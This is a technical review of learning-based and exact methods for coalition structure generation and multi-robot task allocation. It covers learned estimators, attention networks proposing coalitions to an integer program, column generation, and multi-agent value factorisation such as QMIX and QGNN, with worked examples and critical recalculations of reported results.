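The main argument for learning is that problems met in practice have patterns a program can exploit, so random values test this argument poorly. Präntare and colleagues acknowledge the lack of published real data. The strategy game data on which they tested an earlier solver are proprietary.

If the agents, tasks and values are all fixed, there is only one full problem to solve, so training is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes, including the days of tuning. Training makes more sense if the same problem returns with different agents already committed. A hospital might start each morning with some staff assigned and the rest free, while the value of each team stays the same. It could then use one trained estimator for months. To work on new values, an estimator would need some description of them as input, such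 as the pair weights.

### From estimates to complete assignments

In the 2022 study, Präntare and colleagues didn't use their estimates to build complete assignments, because they wanted results that didn't depend on the search algorithm used. They left the choice of algorithm to later work. Their first paper does use estimates to build complete assignments, in a small test where a greedy solver placed 20 agents on ten tasks, each time choosing the option with the highest estimate. The solver ran repeatedly and kept the best assignment it found. The results are averages over five sets of values.

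On normal values, the network did almost exactly as well as the current total, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to add an average gain to that total. The comparison also counted evaluations instead of time, and evaluating an option with a network takes much longer than adding up the current values.

The network did better on a distribution called TRAP, which Präntare and colleagues designed to mislead greedy methods. A coalition of s agents is worth 0.1(s − s²) on average, plus 0.1·s^2.1 if it has ten or more members. Two agents are therefore worth −0.2 on average and nine are worth −7.2, but ten are worth 3.6 and all twenty together about 16. A solver guided only by the current total spreads the agents thinly, and putting two on each task gives a total of about −2. Good assignments are also hard to find by chance, since only 743 of 100 million random ones had a positive total.

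Here the network had learned that large coalitions eventually produce more value, which the current total doesn't show. Its estimates were still unreliable close to the jump at ten agents. The pattern is also very simple. Value depends almost entirely on size, so a plot of value against size would show that all the agents should go on one task.

A learned estimate is useful only if it improves on local search, which does well when it has more than a few milliseconds. In their earlier work on hand-made methods, Präntare and colleagues ran local search with random restarts on problems with 15 agents and five tasks. They tested four distributions, including the two sparse ones. After two seconds, local search had reached about 98% of the optimum on the hardest of the four, so learning could add at most about 2% at that size.

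Large problems leave more room for improvement, though perhaps not through learning. With 1,000 agents, 50 tasks and uniformly distributed values, local search from a greedy start came within 1% of the estimated optimum in less than a second. With normally distributed values, the hand-designed methods reached about 65, while the estimated optimum was 112.5. But those values are independent, so a model could not learn where to find the remaining value, however long it trained.

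A learned estimate might help Monte Carlo tree search. In the same tests, its results worsened quickly above 300 agents because its random completions take a long time with many agents. An estimate of V* could replace these completions, as similar estimates do in programs that play board games. Präntare and colleagues suggested this combination in 2022.

Exact algorithms could use the estimates to decide where to look first, but not to discard unfinished assignments, because a learned estimate can be lower than the true V\*. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) describes the same difficulty in path search, where learned heuristics typically lose the property that guarantees solution quality.

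SALDAE, the recent solver for large coalition structure problems by Taguelmimt and colleagues, relies on hand-made rules instead.

*Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) shows how to measure how much an estimator's errors worsen a search's results. It studies a related problem, drafting in online battle games, where players choose the members of a team one after another. A search picks the members using a learned estimate of how good the finished team will be. Replacing only the learned values with the true ones improved the results by 1.6 points on average, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 6 points across simulated worlds. The same experiment is possible for combinatorial assignment with 15 agents, where an exact solver can supply the true V*. One would run the same search with the learned estimates, the true values and the current total, allow each the same time, and compare the assignments.

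## Learning to propose coalitions to an integer program

An auctioneer can use an integer program to find the best combination of bids because the bidders supply a short list of bundles, but in most other applications nobody provides such a list. In *An attention model for the formation of collectives in real-world domains*, Fenoy, Bistaffa and Farinelli (2024) trained a neural network to generate it. The network proposes coalitions one at a time, and a standard solver then picks the best combination of proposals that don't overlap. They tested the method on grouping commuters into shared cars and students into teams.

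The solver can leave out bad coalitions, so proposing them wastes time but doesn't worsen the result. The result suffers when the network fails to propose a good coalition. Errors are more harmful in the estimators of the previous section, because a single wrong ranking can lead a greedy solver to assign an agent permanently to the wrong task.

### The integer program

Let R be the list of proposals, and let x_C be 1 if the solver selects coalition C and 0 otherwise. The program is

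$$\max \sum_{C \in R} v(C)\,x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{C \in R:\; i \in C} x_C \le 1 \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

If every agent must belong to a coalition, "≤ 1" becomes "= 1".

Suppose the list for the four-agent example contains the four single agents and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,4}. The solver then has to maximise

$$2(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+7x_{12}+6x_{13}+6x_{24}$$

subject to one constraint for each agent:

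$$x_1+x_{12}+x_{13}\le 1, \quad x_2+x_{12}+x_{24}\le 1, \quad x_3+x_{13}\le 1, \quad x_4+x_{24}\le 1.$$

The solver selects {1,3} and {2,4}, for a total of 12. This is the true optimum, although the list has only seven of the fifteen coalitions. If {2,4} is missing from the list, the best remaining choice is {1,2}, {3}, {4}, worth 11. The solver would then return 11 even if {2,4} were worth 1,000. That is the correct optimum of the program it received, and its output does not show that {2,4} is missing.

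### How the network builds a coalition

The network receives each agent as a list of numerical features. These describe a commuter's origin and destination, or a student's gender, four personality scores and seven competence scores. The estimators of the previous section took as input only which agent was on which task, so they could not be applied to agents outside their training data. A network that takes features as input can propose coalitions of new commuters, provided that the formula for a coalition's value stays the same.

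The first part of the network lets each agent's numbers reflect who else is available. It uses attention, an operation that mixes information from all the agents. If hᵢ is the current vector of numbers for agent i, the weight that agent i gives to agent j is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}}}, \qquad u_{ij} = \frac{(W^q h_i)\cdot(W^k h_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where training sets the matrices W^q and W^k, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The network then updates hᵢ with a weighted sum of the other vectors. After three rounds of this, a commuter's vector can reflect whether others are travelling the same way. The order in which the agents are listed makes no difference.

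The second part chooses the members. It averages the vectors of the agents already in the coalition and scores each remaining agent by comparing its vector with the average. It also scores a stop symbol. The probability of each option is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose agent 1 is already in the coalition and the scores are 2 for agent 2, 1 for agent 3, −1 for agent 4 and 0 for stopping. The network then adds agent 2 with probability 64%, agent 3 with 24% and agent 4 with 3%, and stops with 9%.

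Once the network draws the stop symbol, the coalition goes on the list and its members leave the pool. The network builds the next coalition from the remaining agents. When no agents are left, it starts again with all of them. Each pass therefore produces a complete coalition structure, and the solver can combine coalitions from different passes. *Combining Optimization and Machine Learning for the Formation of Collectives* (Fenoy Barceló, 2023) describes experiments in which the network had 50 seconds to propose tens of thousands of coalitions and the solver had the remaining 10 seconds.

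Two other designs failed as proposers. A generative adversarial network learned from random coalitions above a minimum value, but most of the coalitions it generated fell below that minimum. A pointer network, which reads the agents one after another and is sensitive to their order, learned from the solutions of a specialised method that reached 0.98 of the optimum on ridesharing. Its three versions reached only 0.47 to 0.69.

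### Why the list needs middling coalitions

Fenoy and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with the value of each finished coalition as the reward. An older copy of the network builds a coalition from the same starting point, and its value b serves as a baseline. If the new coalition C is worth more than b, training makes the choices that led to it more likely. If it is worth less, training makes them less likely:

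$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(v(C)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(C).$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π_θ(C) is the probability of building C, and α is the step size.

Training on this reward alone can make the network less likely to propose coalitions that belong to the best structure. In the four-agent example with at most two agents per coalition, if the network proposes {1,3}, worth 6, and the baseline copy proposes {1,2}, worth 7, training makes {1,3} less likely, although it belongs to the best structure. Eventually the network would always propose {1,2} first, so every list would contain {1,2} and some grouping of agents 3 and 4, for a total of at most 11.

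To prevent this, Fenoy and colleagues add a reward for variety. The network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[v(C)] + \tau H,$$

where H is the entropy of its choices, which is zero if it always does the same thing and highest if all options are equally likely. If entropy is measured over whole coalitions, the best policy proposes each C with probability proportional to e^(v(C)/τ). With τ = 1, the first proposal in the example would be {1,2} about 53% of the time and {1,3} or {2,4} about 20% each. Some 38% of complete passes would then contain both winning pairs. Fenoy and colleagues measure entropy over the choice of the next agent instead, which changes these numbers but also encourages variety. They set τ to 0.05, because higher values disrupted training.

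To test the entropy term, they compared the distribution of values among the proposed coalitions with the distribution among coalitions in optimal solutions. With the term, the two distributions were closer in 157 of 200 ridesharing problems and in every team problem tested. This shows that the term leads the network to propose more coalitions of middling value. It is weaker evidence that the final solutions improve, because two coalitions with the right values cannot be in the same solution if they share a member. Comparing optimality ratios with and without the term would have tested that directly.

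### Results on shared rides

The ridesharing problems use records of taxi trips in New York, with up to five people per car. The value formula, from *A Computational Approach to Quantify the Benefits of Ridesharing* (Bistaffa, Blum and colleagues, 2019), gives higher values for shorter total distance and fewer cars, and subtracts a penalty for delays. Suppose a driver with a 6-kilometre trip picks up someone with a 4-kilometre trip and drives 7 kilometres in total. The pair saves 30% of the distance, which for two people counts as 0.6 for emissions and 0.6 for noise, and saves one car, which counts as 1. If the driver's delay is proportional to the detour, the penalty is 1/7. Weighting the benefits and the penalty by one half each gives the car a value of about 1.03.

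A solver that leaves everyone travelling alone scores 0, so an optimality ratio of 0.9 is a stronger result here than on the normally distributed values discussed earlier.

Every method had 300 seconds per problem. Fenoy and colleagues used 50 problems of each size and ran each method 50 times on each. The table also includes their results on student teams.

| Problem | Agents | Learned proposals | Specialised method | Best tree search |
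|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rides | 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shared rides | 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Shared rides | 200 | 0.87 | 1.00 | no result |
| Student teams | 50 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Student teams | 60 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Student teams | 100 | 0.92 | 1.00 | no result |

Computing the optimum takes too long with 200 commuters or 100 students, so the ratios in those rows are relative to the specialised method, which scores 1.00 by definition. If that method still reaches 0.98 of the optimum with 200 commuters, the learned method reaches about 0.85.

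On shared rides, the comparison is with Wu and Ramchurn's tree search, which completes each trial greedily. The learned method was clearly better with 50 commuters but only one percentage point ahead with 100. With 200, the tree search found nothing better than everyone travelling alone. Fenoy and colleagues suggest that the tree search struggled because coalition values for shared rides take longer to compute than the random values Wu and Ramchurn tested it on.

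The specialised method, PG2, is the more informative comparison because it also lists promising cars and gives the list to an integer program. The difference is that PG2 builds the list with a hand-made rule. Bistaffa and colleagues start each car with a pair of commuters, usually the most valuable pair and otherwise one drawn at random from the best few. They add passengers in the same way while the value rises, then remove everyone in the car from the pool of commuters and start the next car. In their tests, the list held less than 0.01% of all possible cars. With about 100 requests, the method reached 95.4% of the optimum in a thousandth of the time the exact solution took.

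So at 100 commuters, the gap between 0.98 and 0.90 comes mainly from the quality of the lists. The hand-made rule computes the actual value of every pair and every possible extra passenger before choosing. The network relies on features and what it learned in training, and the program computes a coalition's value only after the coalition is on the list. In the previous section, local search had the same advantage over the learned estimators on pairwise values.

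The number of possible cars helps explain why the ratio falls as the problem grows. There are 2.4 million for 50 commuters, 79 million for 100 and 2.6 billion for 200. A list of 50,000 different cars covers about 2% of them in the smallest case and 0.002% in the largest. More time may not help much, since Fenoy Barceló reports the same three ratios, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.87, for a budget of 60 seconds. If these were separate runs, the extra four minutes did not measurably improve the ratios.

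The details of training mattered more. The ridesharing figures in the table come from a network trained with a baseline copy of itself that changed slightly after every step. When the baseline changed only after the new network clearly outperformed it, the ratios were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.74.

### Results on student teams

The team problems use data on 210 students to be grouped for an English task. A team's utility combines how well its members cover the required competences with how well their personalities fit. The objective is the sum of the logarithms of the teams' utilities, which is highest when the product of the utilities is highest. Two teams with utilities of 0.5 each have a product of 0.25, while teams with 0.8 and 0.2 have a product of 0.16, so the objective favours teams with similar utilities.

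The specialised method here is SynTeam, a local search that Andrejczuk and others designed to recombine teams. Fenoy and colleagues ran 20 problems of each size. SynTeam has no adjustable time limit, so they gave the other methods as long as it took, which was 60 seconds for 50 or 60 students and 180 seconds for 100. The learned method trailed SynTeam by 0.02 with 50 students and by 0.08 with 100, the same gaps as on shared rides with 50 and 100 commuters. The greedy tree search found no valid solution because of the constraints on teams, so the table shows a version that Fenoy and colleagues adapted.

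The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems. If that generator draws its classes from the 210 students, the training problems probably included nearly every test student, though not the same classes. The result would then be weak evidence of how well the network would do at another school.

### What the method gains and gives up

The learned method handles both shared rides and student teams with the same design, whereas PG2 doesn't work on student teams and SynTeam doesn't work on shared rides. Training for each kind of problem used about 200,000 instances and took 12 to 24 hours on one machine with a graphics card. The network needs no further training for a new group of commuters, but it probably does if the problem itself changes. Fenoy Barceló expects that retraining part of the network would then be enough.

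The specialised methods did better at every size in both domains, so the case for learning depends on problems that have no such method. For those problems, the natural baseline is a simple proposer that needs no training, such as one that gives the same integer program a list of random coalitions. The experiments don't include such a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.90 comes from the network and how much from the solver.

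The second step also requires the value of every coalition on the list. Fenoy Barceló could not meet this requirement for warehouse robots that collect and deliver goods. The value of a robot's set of tasks depends on its route, which depends on where the other robots are going, so the values the integer program needs are unknown until all the routes are planned. He had the network assign the tasks directly instead, and concluded that it needed several improvements to compete with existing methods.

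A more basic weakness is that the method gives no bound on the value of the coalitions left off the list. The solver can prove that it has found the best combination of listed coalitions, but a combination that includes unlisted ones could be better.

### Finding the missing coalitions

Column generation, a technique from operations research, supplies such a bound. It also starts with a short list of coalitions, but then searches for others that could improve the solution. *A column generation approach to the coalition formation problem in multi-agent systems* (2004) is an early application to coalitions.

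The first step is to relax the integer program by letting each x_C be any fraction between 0 and 1. Solving this easier program also produces a price pᵢ for each agent, and the prices add up to the value of the relaxed solution. The second step, called the subproblem or pricing problem, looks among all coalitions for the one with the highest

$$v(C) - \sum_{i \in C} p_i.$$

If the result is positive, the method adds C to the list and repeats the first step. If no coalition is worth more than the sum of its members' prices, no coalition structure can be worth more than the sum of all the prices.

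In the four-agent example with {2,4} missing from the list, the relaxed program has a value of 11, and one set of prices is 5, 2, 2 and 2. The pair {2,4} is worth 6, but its members' prices add up to only 4, so the subproblem finds it, along with {2,3,4}, which exceeds its prices by the same amount. Adding {2,4} to the list raises the relaxed program's value to 12, and the prices can then be 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5. No coalition is worth more than the sum of its members' prices, so 12 is optimal. These prices are also the core payments from the section on applications, which had to meet the same condition.

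When the core is empty, the relaxed solution is fractional. In the three-agent game where each pair earns 6 and all three earn 7, the relaxed program gives each pair a weight of one half, for a total of 9, but the best structure is worth only 7. An exact solver then has to split the problem into cases, such as one where agents 1 and 2 are together and one where they are apart, and generate coalitions for each, a method called branch-and-price.

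Even an unfinished run gives a bound. A structure of n agents has at most n coalitions, so if no coalition exceeds its members' prices by more than δ, the optimum is at most

$$\sum_i p_i + n\delta.$$

In principle, one could also compute such a bound for a learned list by calculating prices from the list and checking every possible car once. With 100 commuters, that means planning routes for 79 million cars.

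The subproblem is the difficult part, because solving it for arbitrary values means looking at all the coalitions. It becomes manageable when a formula describes the values. With pair weights, the solver chooses a set of agents that maximises the weights inside it minus the members' prices, and standard software can do this for moderate numbers of agents. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (Olariu, Frăsinaru and Policiuc, 2020) solved problems with 40 and 45 agents this way on an ordinary computer. The program generated at most 1,598 coalitions per problem, out of more than a trillion, and the solutions were within 1% of the upper bound. In a 2021 follow-up, *A Branch and Price Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, problems with 40 agents took 11 to 28 minutes. The method isn't fully exact, because it limits the number of cases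 and stops the subproblem at a numerical tolerance.

Shared rides are harder because even one subproblem involves route planning. *Ride-pool Assignment Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to solve this subproblem with a heuristic, since solving it exactly is NP-hard. A heuristic may overlook a valuable trip, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *Column Generation for Real-Time Ride-Sharing Operations* (2023) saves time by solving only one integer program, after the last round, over the routes generated up to that point.

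### Learned proposals inside an exact solver

Recent work uses learning to speed up column generation without giving up the proof of optimality. *Reinforcement Learning for Solving the Pricing Problem in Column Generation* (2025) applies learning to the subproblem in vehicle routing. *Partial Column Generation with Graph Neural Networks for Team Formation and Routing* (2025) has many subproblems in each round and uses a network to predict which are likely to produce a useful column (a candidate, such as a team with its route). Under a tight time limit, this found more optimal solutions than solving every subproblem each round.

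Liu and Yang (2026), in *Imperfect Is Perfect*, come closest to combining the two approaches. They study delivery routes, where the customers are the agents, each route serves a coalition of customers, and the aim is to minimise cost. A network scores how useful each direct link between two customers is likely to be, and a program uses those scores to build a large pool of routes. In each round, the solver first searches the pool for routes that are worthwhile at the current prices, and solves its own subproblem only if it finds none. The last step is always an exact search over all the routes the relaxed program allows, so the learned pool can't change the final bound.

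On 95 problems with 300 to 1,000 customers, the pool cut the time to reach that bound to 26.1% of a leading exact solver's time. Adding learned starting prices and running the exact search on a graphics processor cut it to 13.2%.

When Liu and Yang started the solver with exactly the routes that the optimal relaxed solution uses, it failed to finish on half of their hardest problems, and a different pool worked better. The four-agent example has the same difficulty. If the list contains only the single agents and the winning pairs {1,3} and {2,4}, the relaxed program already reaches 12, but the prices of agents 1 to 4 may be 2, 2, 4 and 4. The pair {1,2} is worth 7, more than its agents' combined price of 4, so the solver has to add it before it can prove that 12 is optimal, even though the pair isn't in the best structure. Liu and Yang therefore need variety to settle the prices, whereas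 Fenoy and colleagues need it to find a good solution.

It is less clear how much of the speed-up requires learning. The network in the routing experiments learned to imitate routes from a hand-made search method. When Liu and Yang applied the idea to assigning jobs to machines, they filled the list with randomised schedules and used no neural network. The average time fell from 57 seconds to 5, with the same 20 of 25 problems solved to a proven bound. A network that Hijazi, Özaltın and Uzsoy had trained to propose schedules during the search took 171 seconds on the same problems, longer than column generation without any learning.

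All these times are for the relaxed problem, before the solver splits it into cases. Liu and Yang don't know how much faster the full search for an optimal set of routes would be, because no exact solver has a known solution time for problems of this size.

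## Agents that learn to choose their own tasks

The estimators of Präntare et al. and the network of Fenoy et al. both support a central program that can look up or compute coalition values. A team of robots in a disaster area may have no such program. A third approach gives each agent its own policy, which picks a task using only the information that agent receives. All agents pick at the same time, those that pick the same task form a coalition, and the team receives one reward, the total value of the coalitions.

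The single reward makes training difficult because it doesn't show which agents earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose each of 16 robots chooses between two tasks, and each robot that makes the better choice adds 2 to the total. While all the robots still choose at random, the other 15 make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 3.9. This variation makes one robot's contribution of 2 hard to detect, and the difficulty increases as the team grows.

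### Splitting one reward into a value for each agent

Value factorisation trains one value estimate per agent from the shared reward. Let Qᵢ(oᵢ, uᵢ) be the estimate for agent i when it has information oᵢ and picks task uᵢ. The simplest version, value-decomposition networks (VDN), treats the team's value as a plain sum:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(o_i, u_i).$$

For a one-off choice of tasks, training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the team's reward. For longer jobs, the target also includes an estimate of later rewards. After training, each agent picks the task with its own highest Qᵢ, so the sum is no longer needed.

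Suppose two robots receive a team reward of 5 if both take task A or both take task B, 7 if robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B, and 3 if they swap those tasks. Moving robot 1 from A to B always lowers the reward by 2, and moving robot 2 from A to B always raises it by 2. The sum of one estimate per robot can therefore match all four rewards, and each robot can choose the right task using only its own estimate. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports much better results with this method than with two simpler ones, a single central learner and separate agents that each learn directly from the team's reward.

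A sum of the agents' separate values can't match the rewards exactly when one agent's contribution depends on what another does. If a load needs two robots and moving it earns 1, the reward is 1 if both go and 0 otherwise. A sum fitted equally to all four cases gives 0.75 if both go, 0.25 if one goes and −0.25 if neither does. These values are wrong, but both robots still choose to go, because each one's value for going is higher than its value for staying. The choice only requires that the actions that look best to the agents separately also form the best joint action, a condition known as individual-global-max.

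*QMIX* (2018) uses this freedom. It replaces the sum with a mixing function f that must never fall when one agent's estimate rises:

$$Q_{tot} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Under this condition, Q_tot is highest when every agent picks its highest Qᵢ. For the two-robot load, f can be the smaller of the two estimates, which matches all four rewards exactly. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains that f is a neural network with non-negative weights, which a second network sets from the state of the whole environment. That information is available only in training. After training, the team discards f, as it does the sum in VDN. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VDN is now used mostly as a baseline because a simple sum often performs poorly compared with more sophisticated methods.

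### When the best choice depends on another agent's data

Some rewards don't fit any mixing function of this kind. *QGNN* (Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2022) gives a two-by-two example in which two agents earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise.

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 0 | 1 |

When agent 1 switches from A to B, the reward falls if agent 2 takes A and rises if agent 2 takes B. If agent 1's estimate depends only on its own choice, the switch changes that estimate by the same amount in both cases. The mixing function would then have to turn the same change into a loss in the first case and a gain in the second.

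Kortvelesy and Prorok conclude that agents with only local information cannot have suitable value functions in such cases. That conclusion is too strong for this table, because the agents can earn 1 every time if both always take A. They can learn this convention in training even though their estimates never match the whole table. A convention is not enough when the right choice depends on data that only one agent has.

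For example, let a coalition be worth the average of its members' rewards, and let the team lose 10 for an empty task. Agent 1 earns 5 on task A and 3 on task B. Agent 2 earns 6 on one task and 1 on the other. The two tasks are equally likely to be the one that earns it 6, and only agent 2 knows which one does.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total if agent 2 is better at A | Total if agent 2 is better at B |
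|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −4.5 | −7 |
| A | B | 6 | **11** |
| B | A | **9** | 4 |
| B | B | −8 | −5.5 |

Agent 1 should take B in the first case and A in the second, but its own data are the same in both. Without a message, the two agents do best when agent 1 always takes A and agent 2 always takes B, which gives an average of 8.5. If agent 2 can first tell agent 1 its rewards, the average rises to 10. Neither longer training nor a better mixing function can raise the average above 8.5 without that message.

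### Exchanging messages before choosing

QGNN lets the agents exchange messages through a graph neural network, in which each node updates its state from messages sent by its neighbours. The nodes are agents, and a link between two of them means that they can communicate. Each agent starts with a vector xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ that encodes its own data, then updates it twice:

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_{j \in N_i} g\big(x_i^{(l)},\; x_j^{(l)} - x_i^{(l)}\big),$$

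where Nᵢ contains agent i and its neighbours, and g is a small network that all agents share. After one round, an agent's vector can reflect its neighbours' data, and after two rounds also the data of their neighbours. A final network turns the first and last vectors into one value per task, and the agent picks the task with the highest value.

The messages carry data about the agents but not their decisions, so each agent has to anticipate what the others will choose. Kortvelesy and Prorok point out that this is easy if all agents follow the same fixed rule and impossible if they choose partly at random. Agents begin training by choosing entirely at random, and the share of random choices falls to 5% over the first 100,000 steps.

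QGNN also keeps a mixing function with positive weights for training, but with eight agents it has only 193 parameters, compared with 20,481 in QMIX's. Kortvelesy and Prorok argue that the complexity belongs in the agents' own networks, because a mixing function can't supply information that an agent lacked when it made its choice.

### The coalition experiment

The coalition test has 16 agents and four tasks. Each agent's reward on each task is a random draw from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, which has a mean of 2 and a long upper tail. A coalition is worth the average of its members' rewards on its task, a task with no agents is worth −10, and the team's reward is the sum over the tasks. All agents can communicate with each other.

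The best average scores were 4.21 for QGNN and 4.33 for QGNN with the QMIX mixing function. QMIX-Att, an earlier method in which agents share information through a single attention layer, scored 4.06. The three methods without communication levelled off and reached at most 3.53. Kortvelesy and Prorok suggest this is the best a locally greedy policy can do, where each agent takes the task that earns it the most.

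They compare QGNN only with other learned methods and report no optimum, so the yardsticks that follow are the author's own calculations. The chance that a reward exceeds x is (1 + x)e⁻ˣ. An agent's best reward among four tasks therefore averages

$$\int_0^\infty \Big[1 - \big(1-(1+x)e^{-x}\big)^4\Big]\,dx \approx 3.55.$$

The reported scores appear to be averages per task, although the paper describes a sum. If every agent takes its best task, each non-empty coalition is worth 3.55 on average and the four together are worth about 14.2, so the reported 3.53 is close to the value of a single coalition. If the scores were sums, every method would also have done much worse than choosing at random, which gives a sum of about 7.5.

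On that scale, a simple rule does as well as the best learned method. The rule assigns the best agent for task 1 alone to task 1, then the best remaining agent for task 2 alone to task 2, and does the same for task 3. Everyone else goes to task 4. The highest of 16 rewards averages 5.17, the highest of 15 averages 5.10, and the highest of 14 averages 5.02. The 13 agents on task 4 average 2, so the average per task is (5.17 + 5.10 + 5.02 + 2)/4, or about 4.32. Trying each of the four tasks as the crowded one and keeping the best result raises the average to about 4.6.

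| Method | Average value per task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.9 | Own calculation |
| Every agent takes its best task | 3.4 | Own calculation |
| Learned, without communication | 3.53 | Kortvelesy and Prorok |
| QMIX-Att | 4.06 | Kortvelesy and Prorok |
| QGNN | 4.21 | Kortvelesy and Prorok |
| Simple rule, crowded task fixed in advance | 4.3 | Own calculation |
| QGNN with the QMIX mixing function | 4.33 | Kortvelesy and Prorok |
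| Simple rule, best of four crowded tasks | 4.6 | Own calculation |

The value in the second row is 3.4 instead of 3.55 because, in about 4% of problems, a task gets no agents when every agent takes its favourite. The reported scores may slightly overstate performance, since each is the highest average a method reached during training.

The rule works because a coalition's value is the average of what its members earn, so a weak agent lowers the value of a large group only slightly. Take four agents who earn 6, 5, 4 and 1 on task A and 2, 3, 1 and 3 on task B. If each takes its better task, the first three average 5 on A, the fourth earns 3 on B, and the total is 8. If the first agent works alone on A, it earns 6, the others average 2.33 on B, and the total is 8.33. The second and third agents should therefore work on B even though they earn more on A, but only because the first agent earns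 still more on A, which they can't know without its data.

The simple rule scores 4.6, so the optimum is at least that high. The better version of QGNN therefore reaches at most about 94% of the optimum, and the methods without communication reach at most about 77%. Dynamic programming could have found the exact optimum in 4 × 3¹⁶ steps, or about 172 million. That would take around four seconds at the speed Präntare and Heintz measured on somewhat smaller problems.

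This value function allows an even faster method. Once the sizes of the four coalitions are fixed, an agent's contribution to task j is its reward for that task divided by the coalition's size, regardless of the other members. The Hungarian algorithm can then find the best assignment of n agents in about n³ steps. No task should stay empty, because moving the weakest member of a larger group to an empty task removes the penalty and can't lower that group's average. That leaves 455 combinations of sizes to check, or roughly two million steps in all. The problem is therefore easy with four tasks and these values, although Kortvelesy and Prorok motivate the experiment by the NP-hardness of coalition structure generation.

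The experiment is better evidence about the effect of communication than about how well the methods solve the problem. The methods without messages levelled off almost exactly where a rule based on each agent's own rewards would, and both methods with messages did much better. Changing the mixing function had a far smaller effect. Two other experiments in the paper also suggest that communication helps. In a hard scenario of the strategy game StarCraft II, QGNN won 98% of battles and QMIX-Att 96%, while the methods without communication won at most 49%. In a guessing game where each agent's correct answer depended mostly on its neighbours' numbers, only QGNN reached the maximum score.

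### Acting quickly on partial information

A learned policy needs no central computer, can act on incomplete information, and decides in milliseconds once trained, which is an argument against comparing it with an exact solver. The QGNN coalition test can't support that argument, because every agent could receive data from all the others and the whole problem consists of 64 numbers. Each agent could therefore have run the simple rule itself and reached the same answer as its teammates.

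*Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Bezerra, dos Santos and Park, 2024) provides better support. Its simulated robots move on a grid where tasks keep appearing. A task of level 1, 2 or 3 needs that many robots at once, and completing it earns a reward equal to the square of its level. Each robot can detect tasks up to five cells away and exchange planned routes with robots up to eight cells away. Its policy chooses a task again at every step, so the robot can abandon a plan when a better coalition becomes possible.

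The robots' policies were trained with MAPPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses information about the whole grid only during training. A second network learns to predict the team's future reward from the full state, and training makes a robot's choices more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted. MAPPO therefore assigns credit without splitting the reward into a sum or a monotonic mixture.

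The learned policy earned more reward than PCFA, a market-based method in which robots negotiate over coalitions. It did so in all ten settings tested, which had 10 or 40 robots and different rates of new tasks. A decision took 2.1 milliseconds on one processor core. Bezerra and colleagues also trained a policy on a small grid and tested it with up to 1,000 robots, keeping the density of robots and tasks constant. The total reward grew in proportion to the number of robots. Training took up to 68 hours.

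PCFA may not be the strongest baseline for this comparison, because it was designed for robots with better information and Bezerra and colleagues adapted it to short-range sensing and communication. They do not report an optimum, and they describe some results as near-optimal only by comparison with another learned policy, trained specifically for that setting. In the settings where tasks were evenly spread and appeared at random, a simpler learned policy that chose only the robot's next cell did about as well, so picking tasks in advance brought little benefit.

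*SADCHER* (Bichler, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora, 2025) does compare with an optimum. Its problems have three robots and eight tasks at different places. Each task needs certain skills, some tasks must wait for others, and a coalition must stay together until its task is finished. The aim is to minimise the time until the last robot is done, so this is a scheduling problem rather than a single division into groups.

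They tested two kinds of learned method. HeteroMRTA, which other researchers trained by reinforcement learning, lets each robot choose its own next task. Sadcher learned to score each robot-task pair from 250,000 optimal schedules. A central matching step then forms coalitions with all the required skills. The table gives averages over 500 new problems. "Best of ten" means the method simulated ten complete schedules and kept the shortest.

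| Method | Longer than the optimum by | Time per decision | Time for the full schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integer program | 0% | – | 76 s |
| Sadcher, best of ten | 3.8% | – | 5.7 s |
| Sadcher | 6.8% | 22 ms | 0.57 s |
| HeteroMRTA, best of ten | 10.8% | – | 0.96 s |
| Greedy rule | 20.4% | 0.08 ms | 0.0017 s |
| HeteroMRTA | 21.5% | 9.1 ms | 0.20 s |

Robots that chose for themselves did about as well as the greedy rule, which sends robots where they cover the most missing skills. Part of the gap to Sadcher may come from the task order, because Bichler and colleagues adapted HeteroMRTA by blocking tasks until their predecessors were finished, so it could not prioritize tasks that others depended on. HeteroMRTA was faster than the exact program, which sometimes took 12 minutes even at this size and found no solutions within an hour beyond ten tasks and seven robots.

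Solving Sadcher's 250,000 training examples would take one machine about 220 days, if each took the average 76 seconds. The learned methods also lost their lead on larger teams. With 20 robots, the greedy rule outperformed all of them when there were more than about 70 tasks. Bichler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples for large teams, which the exact program is too slow to supply.

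Reinforcement learning needs no such examples, but it has to find good coalitions by chance before it can learn from them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) say in *A Bi-level Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task Allocation with Tight Constraints* that this search often fails when only a few joint choices are feasible. If a task needs three particular robots and each picks at random among 20 tasks, all three choose it on average once in 8,000 trials. In the QGNN test, by contrast, about 96% of random choices leave no task empty, so a learner has little trouble getting started.

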